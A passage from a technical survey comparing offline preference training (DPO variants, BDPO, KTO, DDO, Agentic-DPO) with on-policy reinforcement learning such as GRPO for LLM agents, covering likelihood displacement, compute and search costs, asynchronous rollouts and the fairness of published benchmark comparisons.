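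Length normalisation removes the incentive for a uniform decline in probability, because a drop of 0.01 per token now counts the same in both runs. The model can still widen the gap by making the rejected run less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combined length normalisation with an added likelihood loss and found that the rejected reward fell to −14.2 while the preferred reward stayed within 0.08 of zero. The model still lost ability on some tasks, so keeping the preferred reward steady doesn't rule out damage.

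DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts the penalty $\beta\lambda \max\big(0, \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e_w \mid u)}{\pi_\theta(e_w \mid u)}\big)$ from the margin. The penalty applies only while the preferred run is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. Cho and colleagues argue that this stops the probability of the preferred response from falling but does little to raise it, and that training can still reduce the loss solely by making the rejected response less likely.

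Their own method, bounded DPO (BDPO), replaces the rejected run's probability in the loss with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(e_l \mid u) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(e_l \mid u) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(e_l \mid u).$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the failed run's log-probability from −42 to −60 counts as a drop of only 0.69 nats instead of 18. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair and a steadily falling loss, the preferred response keeps at least half of its original probability. On an instruction-following test, a 7B Qwen model scored 74.3 with BDPO, 73.5 with DPO plus a likelihood loss, 72.7 with DPO and 72.5 with DPO-Positive. Each score comes from a single training run, and none of the runs involved agents. BDPO may also learn little from long failures. Once a failed run's log-probability has fallen by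 3 nats, which over 500 tokens is a drop of about 0.6% in each token's probability, the push to lower it further is only a tenth as strong as at the start.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) doesn't use pairs. If $\rho(e)$ is a run's log-ratio and $z$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference, a good run adds a loss of $1 - \sigma(\beta[\rho(e) - z])$ and a bad run adds $1 - \sigma(\beta[z - \rho(e)])$. With $z$ fixed, making a good run less likely therefore raises its loss term, however unlikely the failed run becomes. In the example (with $z$ at 0), the good run's term rises from 0.50 to 0.62, but the failed run's falls from 0.50 to 0.14, so the total loss still falls. Razin and colleagues left open whether KTO suffers from displacement.

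Changing the data is an alternative to changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores (adjusted for length), and refusals rose more than with an added likelihood loss. For agents, this filter could discard useful failures. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and a run that differs from a success only in the shoe size is a near miss.

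The choice of loss may matter less than this list suggests. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that a 2026 study by Li found that none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Penalising what the model still does

On-policy reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of failures, but only those that the model still produces. This limit matters because lowering one token's score raises the probabilities of the others, and the most likely tokens gain the most. Suppose four possible actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and a large DPO update penalises the last. Although that action had almost no probability to lose, the first can rise to 0.68 while the second falls to 0.25. If the preferred run took the second action, the update has made that action less likely.

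This is called the squeezing effect, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. On-policy training would rarely penalise the last action, because it would sample that action once in a thousand attempts, but training on a stored pair penalises it on every pass. This is another reason to refresh the pairs and to filter out gibberish, as Shi and colleagues did.

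Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested how well a model learns from on-policy penalties alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 maths problems, with eight attempts at each, and updated it on either only the correct attempts or only the incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

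| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

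Penalising only failures nearly matched GRPO's first-attempt accuracy and preserved the model's range of solutions, while rewarding only successes narrowed it. AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that a penalty moves probability towards alternatives the model already gives a fair probability, and has no further effect once the model stops making the mistake. This works when the model already knows a good deal, as Qwen does in maths. An agent whose other likely actions are also wrong would gain less.

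Fresh samples don't remove the problem entirely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that a GRPO update on maths problems sometimes barely raised the probability of correct answers, or lowered it, especially when the incorrect answers were nearly right. Dropping all penalties on incorrect answers raised the probability of correct ones more, but lowered average performance by 1.3%.

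The damage was more serious in search agents. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to answer questions with a search tool. Training collapsed within 300 steps for all four. In the 3B model they examined, correct runs became less likely from about step 60, while rewards were still rising, and the decline sped up after step 120. By step 140, about 60% of failed runs began with a search that returned the same documents as a successful run's, so GRPO was penalising good searches.

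Adding a penalty to GRPO stopped training from collapsing. The penalty applies when an action in a run with an average or better reward becomes less likely, and it acts only on the tokens responsible for the drop. For the 7B base model, average accuracy on seven question sets rose from 35.0% with GRPO alone to 48.0% with the penalty, even though the GRPO score came from its best point before the collapse.

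On-policy training can also penalise broken tool calls directly when they occur. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes deducting 0.1 for any turn with an invalid call. A stored dataset can't provide this correction if the calls only start to break during training.

### Keeping several ways to succeed

An agent can also lose alternative strategies while becoming more successful. If a shopping agent always finds the right shoes through the same search, it has no other method to try when that search fails. DPO trains the agent to prefer successes to failures but doesn't specify how to divide probability among several successes.

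Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, add such a target. Their method, DDO, works offline:

1. Take a successful run and return to up to five points within it.
2. At each point, have a stronger model propose up to three different actions and finish the task after each one.
3. Label each branch a success or a failure.
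4. Train on pairs of branches from the same point. A success paired with a failure has the usual DPO loss, while two successes have a target ratio.

The target takes the reference policy's probabilities for the successful branches, raises them to a power $\alpha$ and rescales them to add up to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a 4 to 1 ratio between two successful actions becomes 2 to 1. The less common action gets a larger share, but the model's original favourite remains more likely. Because every term depends only on ratios, DDO doesn't by itself prevent probability from moving to actions outside the dataset.

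Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7B Qwen3 model on WebShop, a navigation game (BabyAI) and a puzzle game with changeable rules (BabaIsAI). They measured strategy coverage as the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the number of attempts. A 122B model supplied the branches, which were the same for DPO and DDO.

| Training | Success, average of three | Coverage, average of three | WebShop success | WebShop coverage |
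|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting point) | 66% | 0.36 | 26% | 0.17 |
| DPO | 68% | 0.31 | 26% | 0.12 |
| DDO | 76% | 0.40 | 36% | 0.22 |

DPO raised success by two points but reduced coverage, while DDO improved both. When Ko and colleagues changed one action in a successful BabyAI run, the agent trained with DDO still completed the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the agent trained with DPO. On the two games, copying the successful branches without penalising failures reached 72% success with seven times as many training examples, while DDO reached 96%.

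The WebShop results are less certain than the others because success was measured on 50 shopping tasks and coverage on only three. Part of the improvement also came from the branches, which raised DPO's success on BabaIsAI from 78% to 94%. Switching to DDO's loss added another five percentage points.

The agent trained with DPO had also kept the strategies it seemed to have lost. Raising its sampling temperature from 0.6 to 1.5, which made its choices more random, increased average coverage from 0.31 to 0.39 and lowered success by only one point. DDO's clearer advantage is therefore its higher success rate at similar coverage. Like Agent Q, DDO needs an environment that the trainer can return to an earlier state.

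## What each method costs

An attempt at a task costs money before anyone trains a model on it. The agent generates text on graphics processors (GPUs), calls tools that may charge a fee, and keeps hardware reserved while it waits for replies. A stronger model may also write demonstrations, and a judge may read the finished runs. Training then adds the cost of computing gradients, which are used to calculate how to change the weights.

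### One account for three methods

| Cost | Supervised fine-tuning | Offline preference training | On-policy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts and tool calls | Once, before training | Once, before training | Again for every batch |
| Expert tokens | For every demonstration | Only if an expert writes the preferred runs | None, unless training starts from demonstrations |
| Judging | Filters the demonstrations | Ranks the stored runs | Scores every new attempt |
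| Gradient computation | One run per example | Two runs per pair, plus the reference policy's probabilities | Every attempt in the group |
| Waiting for slow tools | Before training | Before training | During training |

Suppose an attempt costs $c$ on average, including its tool calls and scoring, and an update costs $h$ in gradient computation. Over $U$ updates, on-policy training with $B$ new attempts per update and offline training on $M$ stored attempts cost

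$$\text{on-policy: } U\,(Bc + h), \qquad \text{offline: } Mc + Uh.$$

The value of $h$ differs between methods, but for agents the attempts usually take far more compute than the updates. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on software repair, using 16 GPUs for attempts and 8 for updates. The attempts took 5.7 times as long as the updates, so they used about 11 times as much GPU time.

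Another pass over stored data therefore adds only $h$, while another on-policy update adds $Bc + h$. A trainer who wants to compare ten learning rates can also run DPO ten times on the same pairs, but GRPO needs ten sets of new attempts. As the model changes, stored pairs become less representative of what it does, and a trainer who refreshes them has to generate new attempts too.

### A GRPO run on the live web

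Zhou and colleagues measured the cost of on-policy training before choosing an offline recipe for OffSeeker, their web-research agent. They trained an 8B model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, with GRPO for 50 steps on 64 Nvidia H20 GPUs. At each step the model made eight attempts at each of 128 questions, searching the live web. The searches cost about $350 in total, at $1 per 1,000 calls, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes.

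These figures imply 51,200 attempts, with about seven searches each, and between 1,070 and 1,600 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the GPU time would cost $2,100 to $3,200, or six to nine times the search bill. So the GPU time spent on slow attempts probably cost more than the search fees that Zhou and colleagues emphasise.

A longer run could take more time per step, because agents often make longer attempts as training proceeds. In the *Libra* (2026) experiments, the average attempt grew from about 2,500 tokens to 11,500, and attempts gradually came to take more time than updates. Failed tool calls lengthen attempts because the agent then tries to diagnose the error and retries.

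On-policy reinforcement learning also needs extra attempts when those in a group all succeed or all fail. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes replacing such groups with new ones, so at a 5% success rate it takes about 24 attempts to get one useful group of eight. Preference training also wastes attempts when all those at a task score equally, but it generates them only once.

Zhou and colleagues also estimate what other projects spent on searches during reinforcement learning: more than $2,918 for WebExplorer, $4,300 for DeepDive and $360 for ASearcher. For WebExplorer and DeepDive, they assume 15 searches per attempt, about twice the average in their own pilot, so those estimates may be too high. For ASearcher, they assume only 3.5, a figure from early in training. Its agents searched more as they learned, so that estimate is probably too low.

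### What OffSeeker achieved offline

The final OffSeeker recipe has no online stage. Zhou and colleagues generated 66,000 research questions. A language model proposed random nouns, an agent searched the web for obscure people, places and things connected to them, and another model wrote questions that required following several of these connections. Proprietary models then attempted the questions. The researchers filtered the runs for broken tool calls, format, length, correctness and overall quality, and used the remaining 33,000 for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. A language model then ranked the fine-tuned model's own attempts to produce the 21,000 preference pairs.

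The table compares the agent before and after DPO with WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues measured the WebExplorer scores themselves. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, and WebWalkerQA is a set of questions whose answers an agent must find by clicking through websites.

| Test | OffSeeker, SFT | OffSeeker, SFT then DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
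|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, text only | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The gain was only four questions out of 103 on GAIA and one out of 100 on XBench-DeepSearch. Zhou and colleagues call all their improvements over baseline models statistically significant, but a gain of one question on a single pass through a test can't be significant. The scores are also quite noisy. In a separate experiment on context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3 on GAIA and 30.0 on BrowseComp-ZH with a 128,000-token context, three to five points above its main results. The better evidence for DPO is that all six scores rose, as did the GAIA and BrowseComp-ZH scores of both a 4B and a 14B version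 of the agent.

Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation. After training on only 2,000 demonstrations, the 8B model scored 19.7 on BrowseComp-ZH. Training on the rest raised its score to 24.2, and DPO then added 2.4 points.

### Does this show that online training is unnecessary?

The full title of the OffSeeker paper includes the claim that online reinforcement learning is "not all you need" for research agents. The results support this claim if it means that an 8B agent with no online training can match some agents that had it. OffSeeker averages 35.9 over the six tests, close to WebExplorer-8B's 36.2. On BrowseComp-ZH, OffSeeker scores 26.6, slightly above the 25.5 of WebSailor-32B, an older agent four times its size that was trained online.

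The results don't rule out a benefit from online training. WebExplorer-8B leads on BrowseComp-ZH, BrowseComp and XBench-DeepSearch, and the two BrowseComp tests require the most persistent searching. It also learned from well under half as many demonstrations as OffSeeker. Reinforcement learning might have made up for the smaller number, or WebExplorer's demonstrations might have been better. WebSailor-V2 is a larger model, but its big gain from reinforcement learning is a reason to doubt that DPO had achieved all the improvement possible from further training.

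The most useful comparison would be between DPO and GRPO on the same fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues came close. They ran a GRPO pilot starting from a fine-tuned 8B model and tracked its score on a sample of BrowseComp-ZH, but they used the pilot to measure costs and left the resulting model out of their main comparison.

### The costs behind "zero"

Zhou and colleagues list OffSeeker's API cost as zero because they count only search calls made during online reinforcement learning, which OffSeeker does not use. Collecting its training data still required live searches. On a sample of their questions, a strong agent averaged 11.2 tool calls per question. We estimate that the 33,000 demonstrations would have cost about $370, slightly more than the GRPO pilot, if each needed that many calls and every call was a search. Page visits are priced differently, and running code may be free. Runs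 that failed the filters would add to the total.

The proprietary models' tokens probably cost more than the searches. Suppose an average demonstration has 40,000 tokens and takes 12 model calls. At each call the model rereads the history, which averages about 20,000 tokens, so it processes 240,000 tokens per run. For 33,000 runs that comes to nearly 8 billion tokens, or about $8,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million. The total could be much lower with discounts for rereading the same text, or several times higher with a more expensive model.

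However, the GRPO pilot also started from a fine-tuned model, so both routes need the demonstrations, and it is fairer to compare only what came after them. Building 21,000 pairs by the method that Zhou and colleagues describe takes at least 21,000 attempts, because a task never yields more pairs than the number of attempts made at it. At seven searches per attempt, as in the pilot, 21,000 attempts would cost about $145 in search fees. The pilot made 51,200 attempts, at most two and a half times as many.

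The gap is wider for full training runs. At 15 searches per attempt, the estimate for WebExplorer implies about 195,000 attempts, nine times OffSeeker's minimum, and the estimate for DeepDive implies about 287,000. Offline training was therefore probably much cheaper than a full online run, though it was not free.

Stored pairs can be reused without running new searches. One pass over 21,000 pairs, with 512 in each update, takes about 41 updates. Zhou and colleagues describe DPO as a single pass, but they also report taking the model after 200 updates, which would mean nearly five passes over the same pairs. They also released the data, so other groups can train on it without collecting it again.

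Online training can, however, do without an expert. *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, a later paper on ASearcher, describes training a search agent purely by reinforcement learning, with no commercial APIs for data or tools. A developer whose terms of service forbid training on a stronger model's output may care more about this than about the number of attempts.

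### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and later training

A trainer with a fixed annotation budget has to divide it between demonstrations and data for later training. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) studied this split in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples in most experiments. They allocated 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the budget to supervised fine-tuning and the rest to DPO or GRPO. Their models had up to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were school maths, following instructions, summarising and giving helpful replies.

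They looked for a range of good splits instead of a single best one. If $P(s)$ is the score when a share $s$ of the budget goes to demonstrations, a split is near-optimal when

$$P(s) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{s'} P(s').$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, the near-optimal splits covered between 55% and 75% of the possible range on most tasks. This share tended to grow with model size, partly because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, larger models had higher best scores, and 10% of a higher score is more points.

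They then varied the price of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a preference pair. As demonstrations became more expensive, the exact split mattered less. Spending nothing on demonstrations was consistently the worst choice, which fits ETO's failure on a model that had not first imitated successful runs.

They recommend trying the five splits on a small model from the same family, then using the midpoint of the near-optimal range for the larger model. In their data, this kept the larger model within 5% of its best score in 94.3% of cases. This is a practical way to choose a split for a team that can't afford several full training runs.

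Two choices in the study limit how well its findings apply to agents. Its 10% tolerance is wide, since methods in this field often differ by less, and OffSeeker before DPO would count as near-optimal on four of its six tests. The study also leaves GPU time out of the budget, on the grounds that training costs at most $0.0003 per example, while even cheap synthetic annotation costs about $0.001. That is reasonable for short replies, but an agent's attempt at a software task can take several GPU-minutes, so GPU time may be the largest cost for agents.

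### Asynchronous rollouts

Much of the hardware time in on-policy training is lost waiting for slow attempts to finish. In the simplest arrangement, the model finishes a whole batch of attempts before each update. Suppose 63 attempts take five minutes each and one takes thirty. If each attempt has its own share of the hardware, the batch reserves 1,920 minutes of capacity but uses only 345 (18%).

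Such differences are common. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ten Turns*, report that ASearcher's longest attempts during training contained up to a hundred times as many tokens as its shortest. Earlier projects often kept attempts short by allowing ten turns or fewer, but this also prevents the agent from learning to search for longer. Gao and colleagues instead separated the two jobs:

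1. One set of GPUs makes attempts continuously, and each attempt proceeds at its own pace.
2. As soon as enough attempts have finished, another set of GPUs updates the model with them.
3. Attempts still in progress continue, and their later turns may come from the updated model.

"Beyond Ten Turns" used asynchronous reinforcement learning, which made it possible to raise the limit to 128 turns per attempt. Training the 32B agent took about 7,600 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or roughly $15,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. It raised accuracy by 9.1 points on GAIA and 13.4 points on XBench-DeepSearch. The paper doesn't measure how long the same training would have taken with synchronous batches.

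Other projects did measure the saving. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, let attempts and updates take turns on the same GPUs, without waiting for the slowest attempts before each update. Training ran about twice as fast as with synchronous batches and needed fewer GPUs than the usual asynchronous arrangement. With about 6,000 training tasks and no new demonstrations, their 9B model went from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified. (Choosing those tasks was an expense in itself, because the model first attempted every candidate four times. With up to 41,000 candidates, that could mean 164,000 attempts before training began.)

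Better scheduling can remove some of the waiting without separating attempts from updates. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) overlapped the three stages of a software task: starting the test environment, running the agent and checking its fix. While one attempt waited for its environment, others used the GPUs. This ran 1.55 times as fast as a simpler asynchronous scheme, and every update still used attempts from the current model. Training the 32B agent took 4,601 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, compared with 9,180 for DeepSWE, and it scored 39.4% to DeepSWE's 36.4% in the same test set-up. Scheduling explains only part of the saving, because the agent also had a better tool for searching code during training.

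The roughly 64,000 attempts took 4,601 GPU-hours, or about 4.3 GPU-minutes each. At $2 per GPU-hour, an attempt cost about 14 cents, compared with less than one cent for the searches in an average attempt in the GRPO pilot.

Buying more GPUs has a limited effect on speed. When Zhu and colleagues increased the GPUs making attempts from 16 to 24, the attempts took only 10.3% less time. They estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, attempts would take 216 seconds per batch and updates 164, because the turns within each attempt must still run one after another. Their system uses idle training GPUs and spare GPUs that the owner can reclaim at any time. It had 2.2 to 2.8 times the throughput of a system with fixed resources, but it also had up to 12 more GPUs available, so the cost per attempt fell by a smaller factor.

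### What asynchrony gives up

These savings make the training data less on-policy. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that the model may change several times during a single long attempt, and describes ignoring tokens from versions that are too old. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also says that asynchronous training often needs corrections for stale data. *WAR* (2026) reports that early batches contain too many short attempts, because those finish first. An agent could therefore learn mostly from easy tasks at the start of training.

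On-policy and offline training overlap in both the data and the resources they use. Asynchronous GRPO saves time by training on some attempts from earlier versions of the model. Semi-online DPO uses extra compute to generate some new attempts, which keep its preference pairs current.

### Where the gap is widest

Stored data saves more money when each attempt is more expensive. The GRPO pilot made 350,000 searches at a tenth of a cent each, for a total of $350. With a specialised database that charges five cents per query, the same run would cost $17,500, and ten trial runs would cost $175,000. Data for offline training would also cost more to collect, but it could be collected once and reused in every run.

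Live websites add delays and errors to the fees. *MCP-Universe RL* (2026) notes that a tool call can stall for seconds, leaving the GPU idle unless other attempts can use it. GRPO's large batches also send bursts of requests that can exceed a service's limits. When Cao and colleagues trained a research agent, the language model that summarised web pages took 2,102 seconds per training step when run on a single GPU, while a commercial API took 592. When they provided too little capacity, timeouts corrupted the attempts and training needed several steps to recover.

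Trainers can limit the waiting, but this may distort what the agent learns. Zhou and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached ten minutes and counted it as a failure, so a slow website could lead GRPO to penalise a sensible search. *FALCA* (2026) also describes time limits for each attempt, and *REDSearcher* (2026) describes a server with fallbacks for failed searches and page visits. A trainer with stored runs can remove those that broke for technical reasons before training starts, as Zhou and colleagues did with their demonstrations.

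The gap is widest where an action is irreversible. An agent learning to book restaurants on a real website could make up to 51,200 unwanted bookings if it used as many attempts as the GRPO pilot. In practice the trainer would have to build a simulated website, which costs money and may not behave like the real one. A company that already has records of its agent's failed bookings can learn from them without repeating them. *Agentic-DPO* goes further by sampling the agent's wrong action but never carrying it out, so the model can learn to avoid a mistaken purchase without making one. IPR, Agent Q and CSO lack this advantage because they carry out the alternative actions they compare.

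An extra tool call costs almost nothing in a simulated shop or household, or on a local copy of web pages, and the remaining expense is GPU time. Training locally can also prepare an agent for the live web. Gao and colleagues trained a 14B agent entirely on a stored copy of Wikipedia, then tested it with live searches on seven sets of factual questions. A language-model judge accepted 65.6% of its answers, compared with 64.5% for an agent of the same size trained on the live web.

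## Which method performs better when compared directly

A training method that uses fewer resources is only worthwhile if the resulting agent is about as good. Most published scores can't show whether it is, because the agents differ in starting model, data and tools as well as training method.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair test, every method starts from the same model and gets the same tasks, expert runs and budget, measured in money or GPU-hours rather than training steps. Researchers tune each method with equal care and repeat the training with several random seeds.

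Tuning alone can change which method scores higher. Feng and colleagues report that PPO scores 54.4% on ALFWorld with a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, and later papers such as *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeat that score. *SAPO* (2026) reports 93.0% for PPO with the same model. GRPO scores 72.8% in that comparison, so it beats PPO by 18 points or loses to it by 20, depending on which PPO score is used. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its GRPO scores from new runs but copies its PPO scores, which it uses only as reference points.

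Scores also vary with the random seed. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) studies agents that serve simulated users who leave out part of what they want. Three GRPO runs with the same recipe and fine-tuned starting model scored 55.8, 62.0 and 69.6 under the same test condition. Some of that spread is noise from having only 70 test tasks. Scores vary less on large tests. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts the variation between runs at about one point for one model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

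On-policy methods are expensive to tune carefully. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a single GRPO run on a 9B coding agent took between 168 and 401 GPU-hours. Trying five learning rates with three seeds each would take roughly 2,500 to 6,000 GPU-hours, or $5,000 to $12,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A team mainly interested in its own method may well try only one setting for GRPO.

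### Agentic-DPO: contrasting single actions

One study comes closer than most to a fair test of all three approaches. In *Agentic-DPO*, Yixiong Chen and Alan Yuille trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and used three seeds for every method. Their own method combines expert runs with the student's likely mistakes:

1. Fine-tune the student on the expert runs and freeze a copy as the reference policy.
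2. At steps taken from the expert runs, have the current student propose four actions, without carrying any of them out.
3. Discard proposals that are malformed or match the expert's action. Of the rest, keep the one to which the student gives the highest probability. If none is left, skip the step.
4. Train with DPO on the pair, with the expert's action preferred, and keep the SFT loss on the expert's action.
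5. Collect new proposals from the updated student, for five rounds in all.

The preference stage needs no environment, reward model or judge. It uses single wrong actions in situations that an expert reached, rather than failed runs. For example, the shopping agent would never train on a page with size 8 already selected. The stage also treats every departure from the expert as an error. If the student proposed selecting black before the size, training would penalise that harmless choice.

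Chen and Yuille also vary how the data presents the same decision. They use two tool-call formats, keep or rename the tools, and sometimes insert a failed call and its correction earlier in the history. They call this policy-preserving augmentation because the right action stays the same.

The table gives success rates on tau-bench's retail tasks and accuracy on StableToolBench.

| Training | tau-bench, 2B | 4B | 9B | StableToolBench, 2B | 4B | 9B |
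|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 | 45.2 | 50.5 | 65.2 |
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 57.1 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| SFT with augmentation | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 92.2 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 | 85.3 | 88.5 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 94.1 |

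On tau-bench, GRPO beat ETO, which trains on preferences between whole attempts, at every model size. The gap was about three points for the two smaller models and 19 for the largest, 9B. But ETO's scores at 9B had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three runs, so its average of 20.9 has a standard error of about 7 points. The 19-point gap reflects ETO's instability at that size more than its usual performance. Agentic-DPO and GRPO were effectively tied at 9B, since the 1.4-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between seeds. Agentic-DPO's 3.1-point lead at the two smaller sizes is more convincing.

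DFT (dynamic fine-tuning) is a version of SFT that corrects the unusual implicit reward that Jiang and colleagues identified in the ordinary SFT loss. It learns only from expert actions, but with a 9B model it closed about 60% of the gap between SFT and GRPO on tau-bench. Ordinary SFT's results therefore understate how well imitation can perform.

On StableToolBench, ETO matched or beat GRPO at every size. Chen and Yuille suggest this is because GRPO's four attempts often all had the same outcome. The test may also have favoured methods that learn from expert actions. Chen and Yuille describe its evaluation as single-turn exact matching, so it seems to check one action at a time and not whether the agent finishes a task. In tau-bench, the agent's earlier actions affect the later steps, which makes it the better test of multi-turn training.

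The third test, Mind2Web, also checks single steps, using recorded web pages. The 9B model scored 45.6 with SFT, 56.8 with ETO and 64.4 with Agentic-DPO. Chen and Yuille left out GRPO because the recorded pages provide no reward.

The 9B model was also trained on a separate set of tool-use examples and tested on BFCL, a function-calling test, without further training. On the part built from user-contributed functions and requests, the original model scored 56.1, SFT lowered this to 51.5, and Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2. Here the preference stage did more to prevent the drop from SFT than to improve on the original model.

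### How much came from the wrong actions?

On StableToolBench, most of the improvement came from augmentation. Without preference training, it raised the 2B model's score from 57.1 to 83.4, which is 26 of the 34 points that separate SFT from Agentic-DPO. On tau-bench, augmentation added only two points to the 9B model's score, and the preference stage added nearly 18.

That stage contains further imitation, however. Its loss is

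$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}, \qquad \beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\max(|a_w|, |a_l|)}},$$

where $|a_w|$ and $|a_l|$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected actions in tokens, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.008. For a 64-token action, $\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is only 0.001, a hundredth of the $\beta$ in ETO's main WebShop experiments.

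Chen and Yuille work out what this means at the start of preference training. Let $z$ be the scores that the model converts into probabilities for the possible actions, and let $q$ be a distribution with all its probability on the expert's action. Leaving out the scaling for length, and with wrong actions drawn at random from the reference policy, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = \left(\lambda + \frac{\beta}{2}\right)\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - q\big).$$

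The two losses push in the same direction, and DPO supplies 0.004 of the combined push of 0.504, or less than 1%. DPO's share grows later because the SFT push fades as the expert's action becomes nearly certain, while DPO's push against the wrong action barely weakens. Even so, some of the 18 points may come from extra training on expert actions. A run of the same length with only the SFT loss would show how many.

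Neither loss did well without the other. When Chen and Yuille removed the SFT loss from the preference stage, the 2B model scored 72.5 on StableToolBench, 11 points below the augmented SFT model, which is consistent with likelihood displacement. Without the initial imitation stage, the model scored zero because its outputs were no longer in a format that the test could parse.

Adding more wrong actions helped little, with accuracy levelling off at two to four proposals per step. The 9B model reached its best result after one round. Agentic-DPO trained on a quarter of the expert runs matched augmented SFT trained on all of them.

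### Did GRPO have the same advantages?

Chen and Yuille give every method the same models and expert runs, but don't say whether ETO and GRPO had the augmentation. This matters a lot on StableToolBench, where augmented SFT alone beat GRPO at 9B, by 92.2 to 88.6. Without augmentation, the 2B model trained with Agentic-DPO scored 88.0, still three points ahead of GRPO. On a version of the test with reworded prompts, renamed tools and other distractions, it scored 76.6, behind GRPO's 79.8 and ETO's 81.3. The distraction scores need some care, because the same augmented SFT model is reported at 81.1 in the main results and about 61 in a later breakdown.

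The only GRPO setting reported is a group size of four, and no tuning is described. A group is useful for training only if it contains both successes and failures. At a 20% success rate, this is true of 59% of groups of four and 83% of groups of eight. At a 90% success rate, it is true of only 34% of groups of four. Larger groups would have required more compute per step but made each step more informative, so GRPO could well achieve more than the reported 40.0% on tau-bench.

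Chen and Yuille trained on released expert trajectories for tau-bench retail and tested on the released retail tasks, but they do not say whether any of the trajectories came from those same tasks. If some did, every method that imitated them had already seen solutions to part of the test set.

On tau-bench with the 9B model, each Agentic-DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, and each GRPO step took 13.6 times as long. Total training time also depends on the number of steps, so Agentic-DPO would lose its advantage over GRPO if it needed 8.5 times as many. That seems unlikely, but a comparison of total training times would have settled it.

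The study shows that action-level preference training on good expert runs can match a plain GRPO run. It doesn't show that training on stored failures can do the same, because ETO, the method in the comparison that learns from whole failed runs, trailed GRPO on the multi-turn test. Chen and Yuille expect online interaction to help when a task requires exploration far beyond the expert data.

### Other comparisons on the same model

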